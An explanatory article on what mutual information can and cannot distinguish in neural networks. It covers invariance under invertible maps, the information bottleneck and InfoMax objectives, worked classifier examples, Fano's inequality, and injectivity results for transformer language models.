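# What mutual information can and cannot tell apart in neural networks

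## Mutual information and why invertible maps leave it unchanged

Mutual information measures how much one random quantity tells us about another. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 as part of his theory of how many bits it takes to send a message over a noisy channel. Machine-learning researchers use it to describe how much information an artificial neural network's internal activity retains about the picture or sentence it received, and about the right answer. The measure does not depend on the form in which the activity holds that information. If someone scrambles the activity in a way that can be undone exactly, the mutual information stays the same, even though the rest of the network, receiving scrambled numbers, may then give wrong answers. This invariance follows from the definitions in a few lines.

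### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Suppose that X is random and takes the value x with probability p(x). Its entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all values of X and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit a bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, four equally likely outcomes have two, and a certain outcome has none. Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, gives a practical reading: entropy is roughly the smallest number of yes-or-no questions, on average, that will pin down the value.

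The conditional entropy H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains after someone learns the value of a second quantity T, averaged over the values T can take. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

Suppose we pick one of four photographs, two of cats and two of dogs, at random with equal chances. Let X be the photograph and Y its label, cat or dog, so that H(X) is 2 bits and H(Y) is 1 bit. A machine maps each photograph to a number T, which is 0 for the first cat, 1 for the second cat and 2 for either dog. Half the time, T is 0 or 1 and identifies the photograph. The other half, T is 2 and one bit of uncertainty remains about which dog it is. So H(X|T) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits, and I(X;T) = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. T always determines the label, so I(Y;T) = H(Y) = 1 bit.

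The averaging matters because a single observation can leave an observer less certain than before. MIT OpenCourseWare's 2016 lecture notes *Information measures* give an example with two fair coin tosses, where X records whether at least one coin shows heads. The entropy of X is about 0.81 bits. Learning that the first coin shows tails raises it to 1 bit, because X then depends only on the second coin. Learning that the first coin shows heads lowers it to zero. The average of these two outcomes is 0.5 bits, which is less than 0.81, so the first coin is still informative overall.

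An equivalent formula compares the true joint probabilities with what they would be if X and T had nothing to do with each other:

I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [ p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t)) ].

This form shows that mutual information is symmetric, so T provides as much information about X as X does about T. The value is zero exactly when the two are independent. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) restates this property alongside the invariance. The formula contains only probabilities, not the numbers 0, 1 and 2 that the machine printed, so every term of the sum would be the same if the machine had printed 7, −40 and 0.3 instead.

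### Encoder, representation and head

Each layer of a neural network takes the previous layer's numbers, called activations, and computes new ones. If we split the network after some layer, the part before the split is the encoder, which turns an input X into a vector of activations called the representation T. The part after the split is the head, which turns T into a decision. The machine in the photograph example is an encoder whose representation is a single number, and a head for it could be the rule "if T is above 1.5, answer dog". Most encoders in use always give the same T for the same X. Some add random noise, and we describe those with a conditional distribution p(t|x).

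This way of looking at a layer owes much to Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (the first author is the Shwartz-Ziv of the thesis above, under another spelling). They treat a whole layer as one random variable and describe it by an encoder P(T|X) and a decoder P(Y|T). Their decoder differs slightly from the head. P(Y|T) is the distribution of the true label given the activations, and it is determined by the data and the encoder alone. The head is whatever function the network applies next, and it may match P(Y|T) poorly. Retraining or even deleting the head does not change I(Y;T), because I(Y;T) depends on P(Y|T) rather than on the head.

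### The data processing inequality

Let someone compute a new quantity S from T, without looking at X again. They may add randomness, so long as it has nothing to do with X. The data processing inequality is the theorem that

I(X;S) ≤ I(X;T).

Further computation on T cannot recover information about X that T has lost. If S is the result of that computation, then X → T → S is a Markov chain, which means that once T is known, S adds no information about X.

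The proof counts the information that T and S hold jointly about X in two ways. One can learn T first and then S, or S first and then T:

I(X;T) + I(X;S|T) = I(X;S) + I(X;T|S).

Here I(X;S|T) is the average information about X that S adds for someone who already has T. The Markov chain makes this term zero, which leaves I(X;T) = I(X;S) + I(X;T|S). The last term is never negative, because mutual information never is, so I(X;S) ≤ I(X;T). The information lost in going from T to S is exactly I(X;T|S), the average information about X that T would add for someone who has only S.

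In the photograph example, let S merge the two cats, so that it is 0 for any cat and 1 for any dog. Then I(X;S) is 1 bit, half a bit less than before, because telling the two cats apart takes one bit and a cat comes up half the time. I(Y;S) is still 1 bit, so this step discarded information about the photograph but none about the label.

Each layer of an ordinary feed-forward network depends only on the layer before it. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby therefore write the data processing inequality as two descending sequences, one for the label and one for the input. From the first layer to the last, I(Y;T) and I(X;T) can only fall or stay the same, so no layer of any trained network contains more information about the label than the raw input does. Training that makes "cat" easy to read off a late layer doesn't raise mutual information above this limit, but it may well raise usable information, which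 counts only what a limited set of decoders can extract.

### The invariance in two steps

An invertible map f sends distinct values of T to distinct values of f(T), so its inverse f⁻¹ recovers T exactly. Examples include doubling every activation, permuting the neurons, and distorting the activation space in a complicated way that never sends two points to the same place.

Applying f is a case of processing T, so the data processing inequality gives

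I(X;f(T)) ≤ I(X;T).

Undoing f is also a case of processing. Someone who holds f(T) can apply f⁻¹ and get T back without looking at X, so the same inequality gives

I(X;T) = I(X;f⁻¹(f(T))) ≤ I(X;f(T)).

Neither quantity can exceed the other, so I(X;T) = I(X;f(T)). MIT OpenCourseWare writes the argument as a single chain of inequalities that begins and ends with the same quantity, which means every inequality in the chain must be an equality.

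The same argument applies to the label Y. T depends on Y only through the input, and f(T) is computed from T alone, so applying f cannot increase the information about Y. Inverting f cannot increase it either, so I(Y;T) = I(Y;f(T)).

The proof does not require f or f⁻¹ to be smooth, simple or easy to compute. Foresti and colleagues state the theorem for any one-to-one f that is measurable and has a measurable inverse. This technical condition lets probabilities carry over properly, and the functions found in practice meet it. *Beyond Normal* (2023), a paper on evaluating estimators of mutual information, proves a version for continuous injective maps between standard Borel spaces, which include the ordinary spaces of real vectors. An injective map sends different inputs to different outputs but need not reach every point of the output space, so f can copy ten activations into a layer of a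 thousand without changing the mutual information.

Doubling a continuous activation spreads its probability over twice the range, which halves both its density p(t) and the joint density p(x,t). The ratio p(x,t)/(p(x)p(t)) therefore stays the same. This invariance holds for every pair of values separately, before any averaging, as Foresti and colleagues also point out. By contrast, differential entropy, the usual version of entropy for continuous variables, increases by one bit for each activation doubled.

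### Why researchers wanted such a measure

Much of the appeal of mutual information is that it doesn't depend on units or coordinates. The coordinates of a hidden layer are largely an accident of training. If we swap two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, the network computes the same function, so a measure that changed would only be reflecting the order of the neurons. Variances and distances stay the same under a swap, but they change when we rescale a layer and compensate in the next one. Mutual information stays the same in both cases. It also applies to non-numerical variables, or "apples and oranges" in the lecture notes' phrase, so X can be a photograph and Y the word "cat".

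Mutual information also detects dependence that correlation misses. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let T be X². Their correlation is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel, but X completely determines T, and I(X;T) is about 0.92 bits. Correlation measures only linear relationships, so it is poorly suited to networks, which are stacks of nonlinear functions. Shwartz-Ziv gives this as a reason for preferring mutual information.

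Theorists also use the invariance to check their algebra. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) gives an approximate formula for the information that a neural code carries about a category. The formula contains the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the code's responses change with the stimulus. Since this matrix depends on the choice of coordinates but the true mutual information does not, a sound approximation should give the same value after any invertible change of variables. The paper tests this by working out how the matrix transforms.

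Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby base their approach partly on this invariance. They name invariance to invertible transformations and the data processing inequality as two properties of mutual information that are "very important in the context of DNNs" (deep neural networks). They reason that if only the flow of information matters, two layers related by an invertible map are equivalent, even when their individual neurons encode entirely different features. So they describe each layer by two numbers, I(X;T) and I(Y;T), and plot it as a point in what they call the information plane. The paper's best-known claims, about phases of training, rest on how those points move. Layers that differ by an invertible map land on the same point, and many networks with very different architectures can follow the same path through the plane. This is useful to someone who wants to ignore differences in architecture,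 but useless to someone who wants to know which of those networks is better. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby themselves write that the invariance "comes with a high cost".

### Two objectives built from mutual information

So far we have used mutual information to describe an existing network. Researchers also use it as a training objective, training the encoder to minimize or maximize it. Two such objectives dominate the literature.

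Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck objective in 1999:

minimise I(X;T) − β I(Y;T).

The information bottleneck objective favors encoders that keep information about the label Y and discard everything else about the input X. The positive number β sets the relative weight of these two goals. Ideally, the representation would hold all the information X has about Y and as little else as possible, which statisticians call a minimal sufficient statistic. According to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for very special distributions, so the objective uses a trade-off instead.

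The InfoMax objective, which goes back to Ralph Linsker in 1988, is

maximise I(X;T).

Mutual information maximisation trains an encoder, without labels, to retain as much information as it can about the input, usually with some constraint on the type of encoder. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga et al., 2019) describes the variant that most recent methods use. It takes two views of the same input, such as the top and bottom halves of an image, encodes each, and maximises the mutual information between the two representations. By the data processing inequality, this quantity cannot exceed the information that the two representations jointly hold about the whole input, so the two-view objective is a lower bound on the original one. It is also more practical, because both representations usually have far fewer dimensions than the image.

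Optimizing the two objectives on the four photographs leads to different encoders. Each row below lists the numbers one encoder assigns to the first cat, the second cat, the first dog and the second dog.

| Values of T | I(X;T) in bits | I(Y;T) in bits | Bottleneck objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| 0, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 − β |
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 − 0.5β |
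| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

InfoMax selects the first row, which keeps all four photographs distinct. The bottleneck objective, for which lower scores are better, selects the fourth row whenever β is greater than 1. That encoder keeps the label but discards which cat or dog it was. When β is below 1, keeping the label raises the score, so the objective selects the encoder that discards everything.

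Both objectives depend only on mutual information, so invertible maps leave them unchanged too. Replacing T with f(T), where f is invertible, changes neither term of the bottleneck objective nor the InfoMax value. In the two-view version, a different invertible map can be applied to each representation. Every invertible recoding of an optimal representation is therefore also optimal, and Tschannen and colleagues worry that such an objective may for that reason produce highly entangled representations. For example, the representation in the table's first row can be recoded so that the cats are assigned 3 and 0 and the dogs 2 and 1. The InfoMax value is still 2 bits, but a single threshold on T can no longer separate the cats from the dogs.

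## Find out which differences the measure ignores

Suppose two networks' representations have the same mutual information with the label, and someone concludes that they are equally good for classification. We can test this kind of conclusion before collecting any data. We first list the transformations that leave the mutual information unchanged. Then we take one of the networks, build a second that differs from it only by one of those transformations, and ask whether their representations are equally good for classification. If they aren't, equal mutual information cannot support the conclusion.

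Mutual information stays the same under every invertible map of T or X. *Adaptation of olfactory receptor abundances for efficient coding* (2018), which models the sense of smell, derives this for smooth invertible maps, showing that recoding the receptors' responses, the odor concentrations or both does not change the information. Duplicating a neuron, adding a neuron that outputs pure noise or replacing the head also leaves mutual information unchanged. Some non-invertible maps preserve I(Y;T) too. For example, an encoder can merge two inputs without changing I(Y;T) if both have the same label probabilities, like the two dogs in the photograph example.

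### Four inputs and two networks

In this example, two networks each represent each of four equally likely inputs as a single number, T. The inputs have labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, in that order. The head of each network outputs 1 if T is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

| Input | Label | T in network A | A's decision | T in network B | B's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
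| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

Both networks assign a different number to each input, so T identifies the input and I(X;T) = H(X) = 2 bits. The input determines the label, so I(Y;T) = 1 bit. The bottleneck objective is therefore 2 − β for both networks. The map from A's outputs to B's swaps 0.2 with 0.9 and leaves every other number unchanged, so applying it twice restores the original outputs.

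A is always right. B is right only on inputs 1 and 4, which is no better than tossing a coin. When B answers 0, the input is 1 or 2, which have different labels. When it answers 1, the input is 3 or 4, which also have different labels. B's decision therefore leaves the label as uncertain as before. If Ŷ is a network's decision, I(Y;Ŷ) is 0 bits for B and 1 bit for A.

This is consistent with the invariance because the threshold is not an invertible map. It merges 0.1 with 0.2 and 0.8 with 0.9. In A the merged numbers belong to inputs with the same label, so the label can still be recovered, but in B they belong to inputs with different labels.

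In a layer with two or more neurons, a smooth invertible map can carry any finite set of points to any other arrangement of the same number of points. B may look contrived because this isn't true in one dimension. A continuous invertible map of the number line must either keep the order of the numbers or reverse it, so it could not produce B from A.

B is one of 24 networks we can make by assigning the numbers 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 to the four inputs, and all 24 have the same two mutual informations. With the threshold at 0.5, four of them are always right, sixteen are right half the time, and four are always wrong. The decisions of the always-wrong networks still carry a full bit about Y, because someone who knew they were always wrong could reverse every answer. So mutual information differs from accuracy even when we compute it on the decisions themselves.

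The ordinary training loss does separate A from B. Suppose we read T as the network's stated probability that the label is 1. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the average of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the network gave to the correct label. It comes to about 0.24 bits for A and 1.53 bits for B. A network that always output 0.5 would get 1 bit, so B does worse than one that ignores its input. *Category learning in deep neural networks* splits this kind of loss into a part for the encoder and a part for the decision stage. For cross-entropy the split is

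average loss = H(Y|T) + average of D( P(Y|T) ‖ Q(Y|T) ).

Here Q(Y|T) is the probabilities the head outputs, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which is zero only when the two distributions agree. H(Y|T) equals H(Y) − I(Y;T), so it depends on the network only through mutual information, and it is zero for both A and B. The whole difference between 0.24 and 1.53 bits therefore comes from the KL term, which measures how far the head's probabilities are from the true distribution of Y given T.

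### Whether the head can undo the map

B's mistakes come from keeping A's head. Let f be the map that turns A's representation T into B's, and let h be A's head. A new head for B that applies f⁻¹ and then h computes h(f⁻¹(f(T))) = h(T), which is A's decision on every input. The repaired B then differs from A only in its internal numbers. On the four values that occur, the new head answers 1 if its input lies between 0.15 and 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

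Real networks can undo a linear map even more easily. If we multiply the representation by an invertible matrix, we can multiply the next layer's weights by the inverse matrix, and the output stays the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) notes that such a change doesn't seem to affect how a network operates but does affect training. For example, if we double one activation and halve its weight, the output stays the same, but the gradient with respect to the weight is twice as large, and each unit of change in the weight moves the output twice as far. One step of gradient descent at the same learning rate therefore moves the output four times as far. So a claim about how quickly a network will adapt to a new task can fail the check even when every current decision is identical.

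Decisions do change if the head stays fixed, or if it can adapt only within a family too narrow to contain the inverse. For B, the result depends on how much freedom the head has:

| Head attached to network B | Inputs classified correctly | I(Y;Ŷ) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed at 0.5 | 50% | 0 bits |
| Best single threshold | 75% | 0.31 bits |
| Answer 1 between 0.15 and 0.85 | 100% | 1 bit |

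I(Y;T) is 1 bit in every row. Arguments about invariance often go wrong by switching between rows. Someone who defends mutual information by saying that "the network can always undo the map" assumes a head like the one in the last row. But someone who deploys an encoder with a head already in place, or trains only a linear head on it, may be in one of the rows above. *Aggregated Learning* (2020) makes the same distinction about the bottleneck objective, noting that finding the optimal representation does not yet solve the classification problem because someone still has to build a classifier on it.

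### Four properties of a representation for classification

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, list what a classifier's representation should be like. They offer the list as a set of guiding principles and leave precise mathematical definitions to later work. The representation should be

- informative, meaning that it contains as much information about Y as the input does;
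- compressed, meaning that it contains no more about X than one needs to determine Y;
- simply decodable, meaning that a simple function can read Y from it;
- robust, meaning that a little noise or a mild distortion of the input does not change it much.

Which functions count as simple depends on the system that receives the representation. Many networks just pick the output neuron with the largest activation, so for them a representation is decodable by a simple function only if that rule gives the correct answer.

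According to Amjad and Geiger, networks have traditionally been trained to produce representations that are informative and easy to decode, and squared error and cross-entropy serve both aims. Proponents of the information bottleneck added compression, hoping that a network that discards the details of individual examples will overfit less. The two terms of the bottleneck objective measure informativeness and compression. Amjad and Geiger argue that the objective does not address ease of decoding or robustness, because it gives the same score to an easily decoded representation and an invertibly scrambled copy of it.

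The objective covers compression only in a statistical sense. Amjad and Geiger also mention a geometric sense, in which the encoder maps the inputs of each class to a tight cluster far from the other classes. Network A does roughly this, with one class at 0.1 and 0.2 and the other at 0.8 and 0.9. In network B, each of those pairs contains one input from each class, but I(X;T) is 2 bits in both networks.

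Their example of simple decoding has the same structure as the four inputs above. The input is a point in the plane that falls in one of four separate regions, whose classes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. They compare two functions of the input that small networks can compute. Both outputs determine the class completely and have the same mutual information with the input, but thresholding at ½ recovers the class from only one, while the other needs a more elaborate rule. In a version with continuous outputs (where I(X;T) is infinite, a separate problem), they give each region a probability of ¼ and threshold both outputs at ½. Each thresholded output then has 1 bit of information about X, but one has 1 bit about Y and the other has none. They make the case about robustness with separate examples.

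Amjad and Geiger chose simple synthetic cases to show each shortcoming in isolation. The cases prove that the objective permits a representation like B's, but they don't measure how often training would produce one. The bottleneck's defenders can also point out that neither A nor B minimizes the objective when β is above 1, because, as with the photographs, merging the inputs that share a label gives a lower score. At that minimum, T takes just one value per label, and a retrained threshold can separate two values wherever they lie. So in a case like this, exact minimization with a retrained head does give simple decoding. The criticism still holds for encoders that stop short of the minimum, and for heads fixed in advance, since both values could lie on the same side of 0.5.

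Researchers often want a disentangled representation, whose features are statistically independent of one another. Amjad and Geiger left this property off their list because independence does not necessarily improve classification, and because features that people understand, such as an object's size and weight, are often dependent. Researchers who do want independence usually need a measure other than I(X;T), and each of those measures has its own list of transformations that it ignores.

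### What other measures ignore

The table compares mutual information with four quantities common in work on representations. For continuous variables, the entries apply when the maps are smooth and the quantities are finite.

| Quantity | Stays the same under | Can change under |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information I(X;T) | any invertible map of T or of X | merging values of T |
| Differential entropy of T | shifts, rotations, swapping neurons | rescaling and other changes of volume |
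| Total correlation of T | a separate invertible map for each neuron, swapping neurons | rotations and other mixing of neurons |
| Fisher information in T about a stimulus | any invertible map of T | a change of units for the stimulus |
| KL divergence between two distributions of T | the same invertible map applied to both | a map applied to only one |

Differential entropy changes by a known amount. If f is a smooth invertible map, then

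h(f(T)) = h(T) + average of log₂ |det J(T)|,

where h is differential entropy and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches volume near a point. Halving all the activations in a layer of 100 neurons lowers the differential entropy by 100 bits, although anyone could double them again and get everything back. A claim that a layer "compresses" its input because its differential entropy fell therefore fails the check, since training may only have shrunk the weights.

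Total correlation measures how much the neurons in a layer duplicate one another. *Information Theory Measures via Multidimensional Gaussianization* (Laparra, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the sum of the neurons' individual entropies minus their joint entropy. It is zero when the neurons are independent, so researchers use it to measure disentanglement. Recoding each neuron separately does not change it, but a rotation can create or remove it. For example, if two independent neurons have normal distributions with variances 4 and 1, rotating the plane of their activations by 45 degrees gives new coordinates with a correlation of 0.6 and raises the total correlation from zero to about 0.32 bits.

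An invertible map can also remove total correlation altogether. Laparra, Camps-Valls and Malo (2011), in *Iterative Gaussianization*, describe a procedure that alternates two steps. The first reshapes each coordinate separately until it has a normal distribution, which leaves the total correlation unchanged. The second rotates the result, and they prove that a rotation at this point never increases the total correlation. Repeating the steps brings the data toward independent normal coordinates, whose total correlation is zero. *Information in a recurrent Retina-V1 network with realistic noise, feedback and nonlinearities* (2026) uses this procedure to measure total correlation. Because the end point is zero, the reductions along the way add up to the total correlation of the original data. Each step is invertible, so the final representation has the same mutual information with the input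 X as the original, even if the original coordinates were highly redundant and the final ones are independent.

The KL divergence between two distributions of activations does not change when the same invertible map transforms both. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves this for every f-divergence, a family of measures that compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. *Cramer-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry* (2013) describes KL divergence as the most fundamental f-divergence and adds that merging values makes two distributions harder to tell apart. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and T and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so its invariance is a special case of the theorem for f-divergences. Replacing KL with another f-divergence in the definition of mutual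 information would therefore not help separate A from B.

If the map acts on only one of the distributions, the divergence can change a lot. For example, two identical normal distributions have a KL divergence of zero, but doubling the values of one raises its divergence from the other to about 1.16 bits. A divergence of zero between two networks' activations, however, may mean little. A and B output the same four numbers equally often, so the KL divergence between their output distributions is zero.

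Fisher information depends on the units of the stimulus. If we double all the numbers that describe the stimulus, any given change becomes twice as large, and the Fisher information falls to a quarter. Recoding T by a smooth invertible map leaves the Fisher information unchanged, because the map does not depend on the stimulus. So Fisher information can describe how finely an encoder distinguishes nearby stimuli, which mutual information does not do, but it does not show how hard T is to decode.

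These invariances hold for exact mutual information, but an approximation may not share them. *Information-Theoretic Bounds and Approximations in Neural Population Coding* (2016) shows that bringing the input closer to a normal distribution with a suitable invertible map makes an approximate formula for mutual information more accurate.

### What mutual information does establish

Another network, C, outputs 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 for the same four inputs. With the threshold at 0.5, it makes the same decisions as B, so accuracy cannot distinguish the two networks. Mutual information can, because I(Y;T) is 1 bit for B and zero for C. A better head would fix B's errors but not C's, because C's encoder has merged inputs with different labels and, by the data processing inequality, no head can recover the lost information.

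Mutual information therefore suits claims that cover every possible decoder. For example, the claim that nobody could infer a patient's diagnosis Y from a representation T requires exactly that I(Y;T) = 0. The invariance is an advantage here because if I(Y;T) = 0, no decoder, however complicated, can infer the diagnosis from T.

When some label information survives, Fano's inequality sets a limit on accuracy. Robert Fano derived it in the early 1950s. Let M be the number of classes and P the probability that the decision Ŷ is wrong. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the inequality as

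H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ H₂(P) + P log₂(M − 1),

where H₂(P) = P log₂(1/P) + (1 − P) log₂(1/(1 − P)) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. They explain it by imagining that we resolve the remaining uncertainty about Y in two steps. We first ask whether the decision is right, and that answer is worth H₂(P) bits. If the decision is wrong, which happens a fraction P of the time, the true label is one of the other M − 1, so at most log₂(M − 1) bits remain. By the data processing inequality, H(Y|T) ≤ H(Y|Ŷ), so we can put H(Y|T) on the left-hand side, and the inequality then holds for every head at once.

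With ten equally common classes, the label's entropy is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so a representation with I(Y;T) = 2 bits leaves H(Y|T) = 1.32 bits. The right-hand side of Fano's inequality must be at least this large. It is only 0.79 bits at an error rate of 10% and reaches 1.32 at about 19.3%, so every head on this representation, however large or well trained, has at least that error rate. Reversing the calculation shows that 95% accuracy on ten balanced classes requires a representation with at least 2.88 bits about the label.

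Many papers quote a simpler form for balanced classes,

P ≥ 1 − (I(Y;T) + 1) / log₂ M.

For the ten-class example, the simple form gives 9.7%, about half the true limit. Scarlett and Cevher warn that it is useless with two classes, because its lower limit is never above zero. The exact form still works there, and gives a minimum error rate of about 11% when the classes are balanced and there is half a bit of label information.

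Fano's inequality sets an upper limit on the best head's accuracy, but even the best head may not come close to that limit. *A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information* (Hledík, Sokolowski and Tkačik, 2018) discusses the opposite bound, a lower limit on the best head's accuracy at a given H(Y|T). In the ten-class example, the best head's error rate can be as high as 59%, which happens when T always narrows the label down to two or three equally likely candidates. With 2 bits of label information, the best possible accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 41% to about 81%.

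This range is wide enough that a representation with more information about the label can allow lower accuracy. Suppose one representation reveals only which of five pairs the class belongs to. It has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits about the label, and no head can be right more than half the time. Another representation is a noisy copy of the label, correct 80.7% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be any of the nine wrong classes. It has only 2 bits, but a head that predicts the copied label matches its 80.7% accuracy. The two measures rank these representations differently even when any head is allowed, so invariance is not the only reason to distinguish information from accuracy.

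Using Fano's inequality on a real network requires an upper limit on I(Y;T), but the information in a trained head's decisions gives only a lower limit. Hledík and colleagues note that neuroscientists use decoders to get the same kind of lower limit, and that how far this limit falls below the true value is unknown. For B with the threshold at 0.5, the lower limit is 0 bits and the true value is 1. Hledík and colleagues also derive an upper limit from the decoder's table of right and wrong answers, but it holds only for a decoder that always picks the most probable label given T. The 0.5 threshold on B does not do that, so the formula would wrongly give an upper limit of 0 bits. Researchers seldom have proof that a trained head is the best possible one, so its mistakes alone do not show that the encoder has lost the information.

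## Check that the quantity is finite and measurable

Mutual information can be the right kind of measure for a claim and still have no useful value. In an ordinary trained network, I(X;T) is often infinite, or equal to the entropy of the input in every layer and stage of training. A reported value of, say, 4.2 bits for a layer then depends more on the method of measurement than on the network. The second check is to work out the true value on paper and see whether it could differ between the networks, layers or training stages being compared.

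Most encoders are deterministic, which makes I(X;T) easier to calculate. The input X determines the representation T, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals the representation's entropy, H(T).

### Continuous inputs

Let X be a number drawn uniformly from the range 0 to 1, and let T equal X. The first n binary digits of T give n bits of information about X. By the data processing inequality, T gives at least as much information about X as those digits do. This holds for every n, so I(X;T) is infinite.

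Amjad and Geiger prove that the same thing happens in deep networks. Their Theorem 1 has two conditions:

- at least part of the input's distribution is continuous, with a probability density that is continuous on some closed and bounded region;
- the activation function either is smooth with a slope that is always positive, like tanh and the sigmoid, or is bi-Lipschitz, like the leaky ReLU, meaning that it never stretches or shrinks distances by more than fixed factors.

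Under these conditions, I(X;T) is infinite in every layer of a deterministic feed-forward network for almost every choice of weights. The exceptions, such as setting all the weights to zero, have zero volume in the space of possible weights. The theorem also covers layers with more neurons than the input has dimensions. An earlier argument did not apply to these layers because it assumed a continuous T, and their activations lie on a lower-dimensional surface with no density in the full activation space.

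I(Y;T) cannot exceed H(Y), so it stays finite and cannot offset the infinite I(X;T). The bottleneck objective is therefore infinite for almost all weights and cannot be used to rank networks. Amjad and Geiger give this infinite value in reply to researchers who had described the objective as hard to compute. An estimator run on samples will still return a finite number, but that number depends on the estimator and the dataset.

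The theorem doesn't cover the ordinary ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input and so can merge a whole region into one value. Amjad and Geiger build a small ReLU network whose output T is 0 when X is below some number a, rises to 0.25 as X goes from a to a + 0.25, and stays there. Suppose X falls only in a few separate intervals. If the rise from 0 to 0.25 happens in a gap between intervals, T takes at most two values, so I(X;T) is at most 1 bit. Shifting a so that the rise overlaps one of the intervals makes I(X;T) infinite.

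### Finite datasets

A real dataset has a finite number of examples, N. If we treat them as equally likely, H(X) is log₂ N, and I(X;T) cannot be larger. I(X;T) equals log₂ N whenever no two examples produce exactly the same activations, which is usually the case. With 50,000 training images, it is then 15.6 bits regardless of how well the network performs.

A small change to the weights moves the activations but seldom makes two of them coincide exactly. Amjad and Geiger conclude that I(X;T) and I(Y;T) are piecewise constant in the weights, jumping only when two examples merge or separate. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent no direction for updating the weights. The jumps are also tiny, since merging two of N equally likely examples lowers I(X;T) by 2/N bits, or 0.0002 bits for a dataset of 10,000. Amjad and Geiger cite an experiment in which I(X;T) stayed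 at the logarithm of the dataset's size throughout training.

### Language models keep every prompt distinct

A language model's input is already discrete, since a prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, up to some maximum length. There are finitely many prompts, so H(X) is finite. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, the architecture of most current language models, different prompts give different activation vectors at the last token with probability one. The model uses this vector to predict the next token. The result contradicts what was a common assumption, that the model gradually discards information about the prompt because normalization and attention can each send different vectors to the same output.

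The proof uses real-analytic functions, which a power series describes exactly near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are the usual parts of a transformer with smooth activation functions such as GELU or tanh. In such a transformer, the squared distance h(θ) between the last-token vectors of two different prompts is also a real-analytic function of the model's weights θ. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.

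So it is enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final vectors. If the prompts end differently, we can choose weights that make the final vector depend only on the last token and its position. If they differ earlier, we can make one attention head attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copy that token into the final vector. The set of weights at which the two prompts collide therefore has zero volume. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the set of weights at which at least one pair collides also has zero volume, and a random initialization has zero probability of producing a collision.

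Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent has zero probability of moving the weights onto a collision in any finite number of steps. They treat each step as a map from the space of weights to itself. Outside a set of weights with zero volume, this map can stretch and bend a region but cannot flatten it. Weights that start out spread over a volume therefore stay spread over one. The result holds for step sizes between 0 and 1 and for any choice of training batches.

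The theorem's "probability one" applies to real numbers with unlimited digits. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to each layer separately and lists its limits. Computers store weights on a finite grid, where the idea of zero volume no longer applies. The proof also doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, and its formal scope excludes networks with ordinary ReLUs. We therefore need experiments to check whether injectivity fails in practice.

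Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two general text collections and Python code, and compared the last-token vectors of all pairs, about 5 billion in total. They found no collisions, which they defined as two vectors within 0.000001 of each other. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts' vectors.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
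|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and added each token in the vocabulary to them in turn. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they compared more than 343 billion pairs per model and again found no collision. Both tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they support the theorem but don't prove that it holds on real hardware.

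Someone can build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding (the vector that represents a token at the model's input), so that swapping them changes nothing downstream. Quantisation, which rounds numbers to a few allowed values, is a more practical concern, and its effect depends on what gets rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 8 and 4 bits and found no collisions, and the smallest distances grew by factors of roughly 1.5 to 5. Rounding the weights changes the function, but its outputs can still take a great many values.

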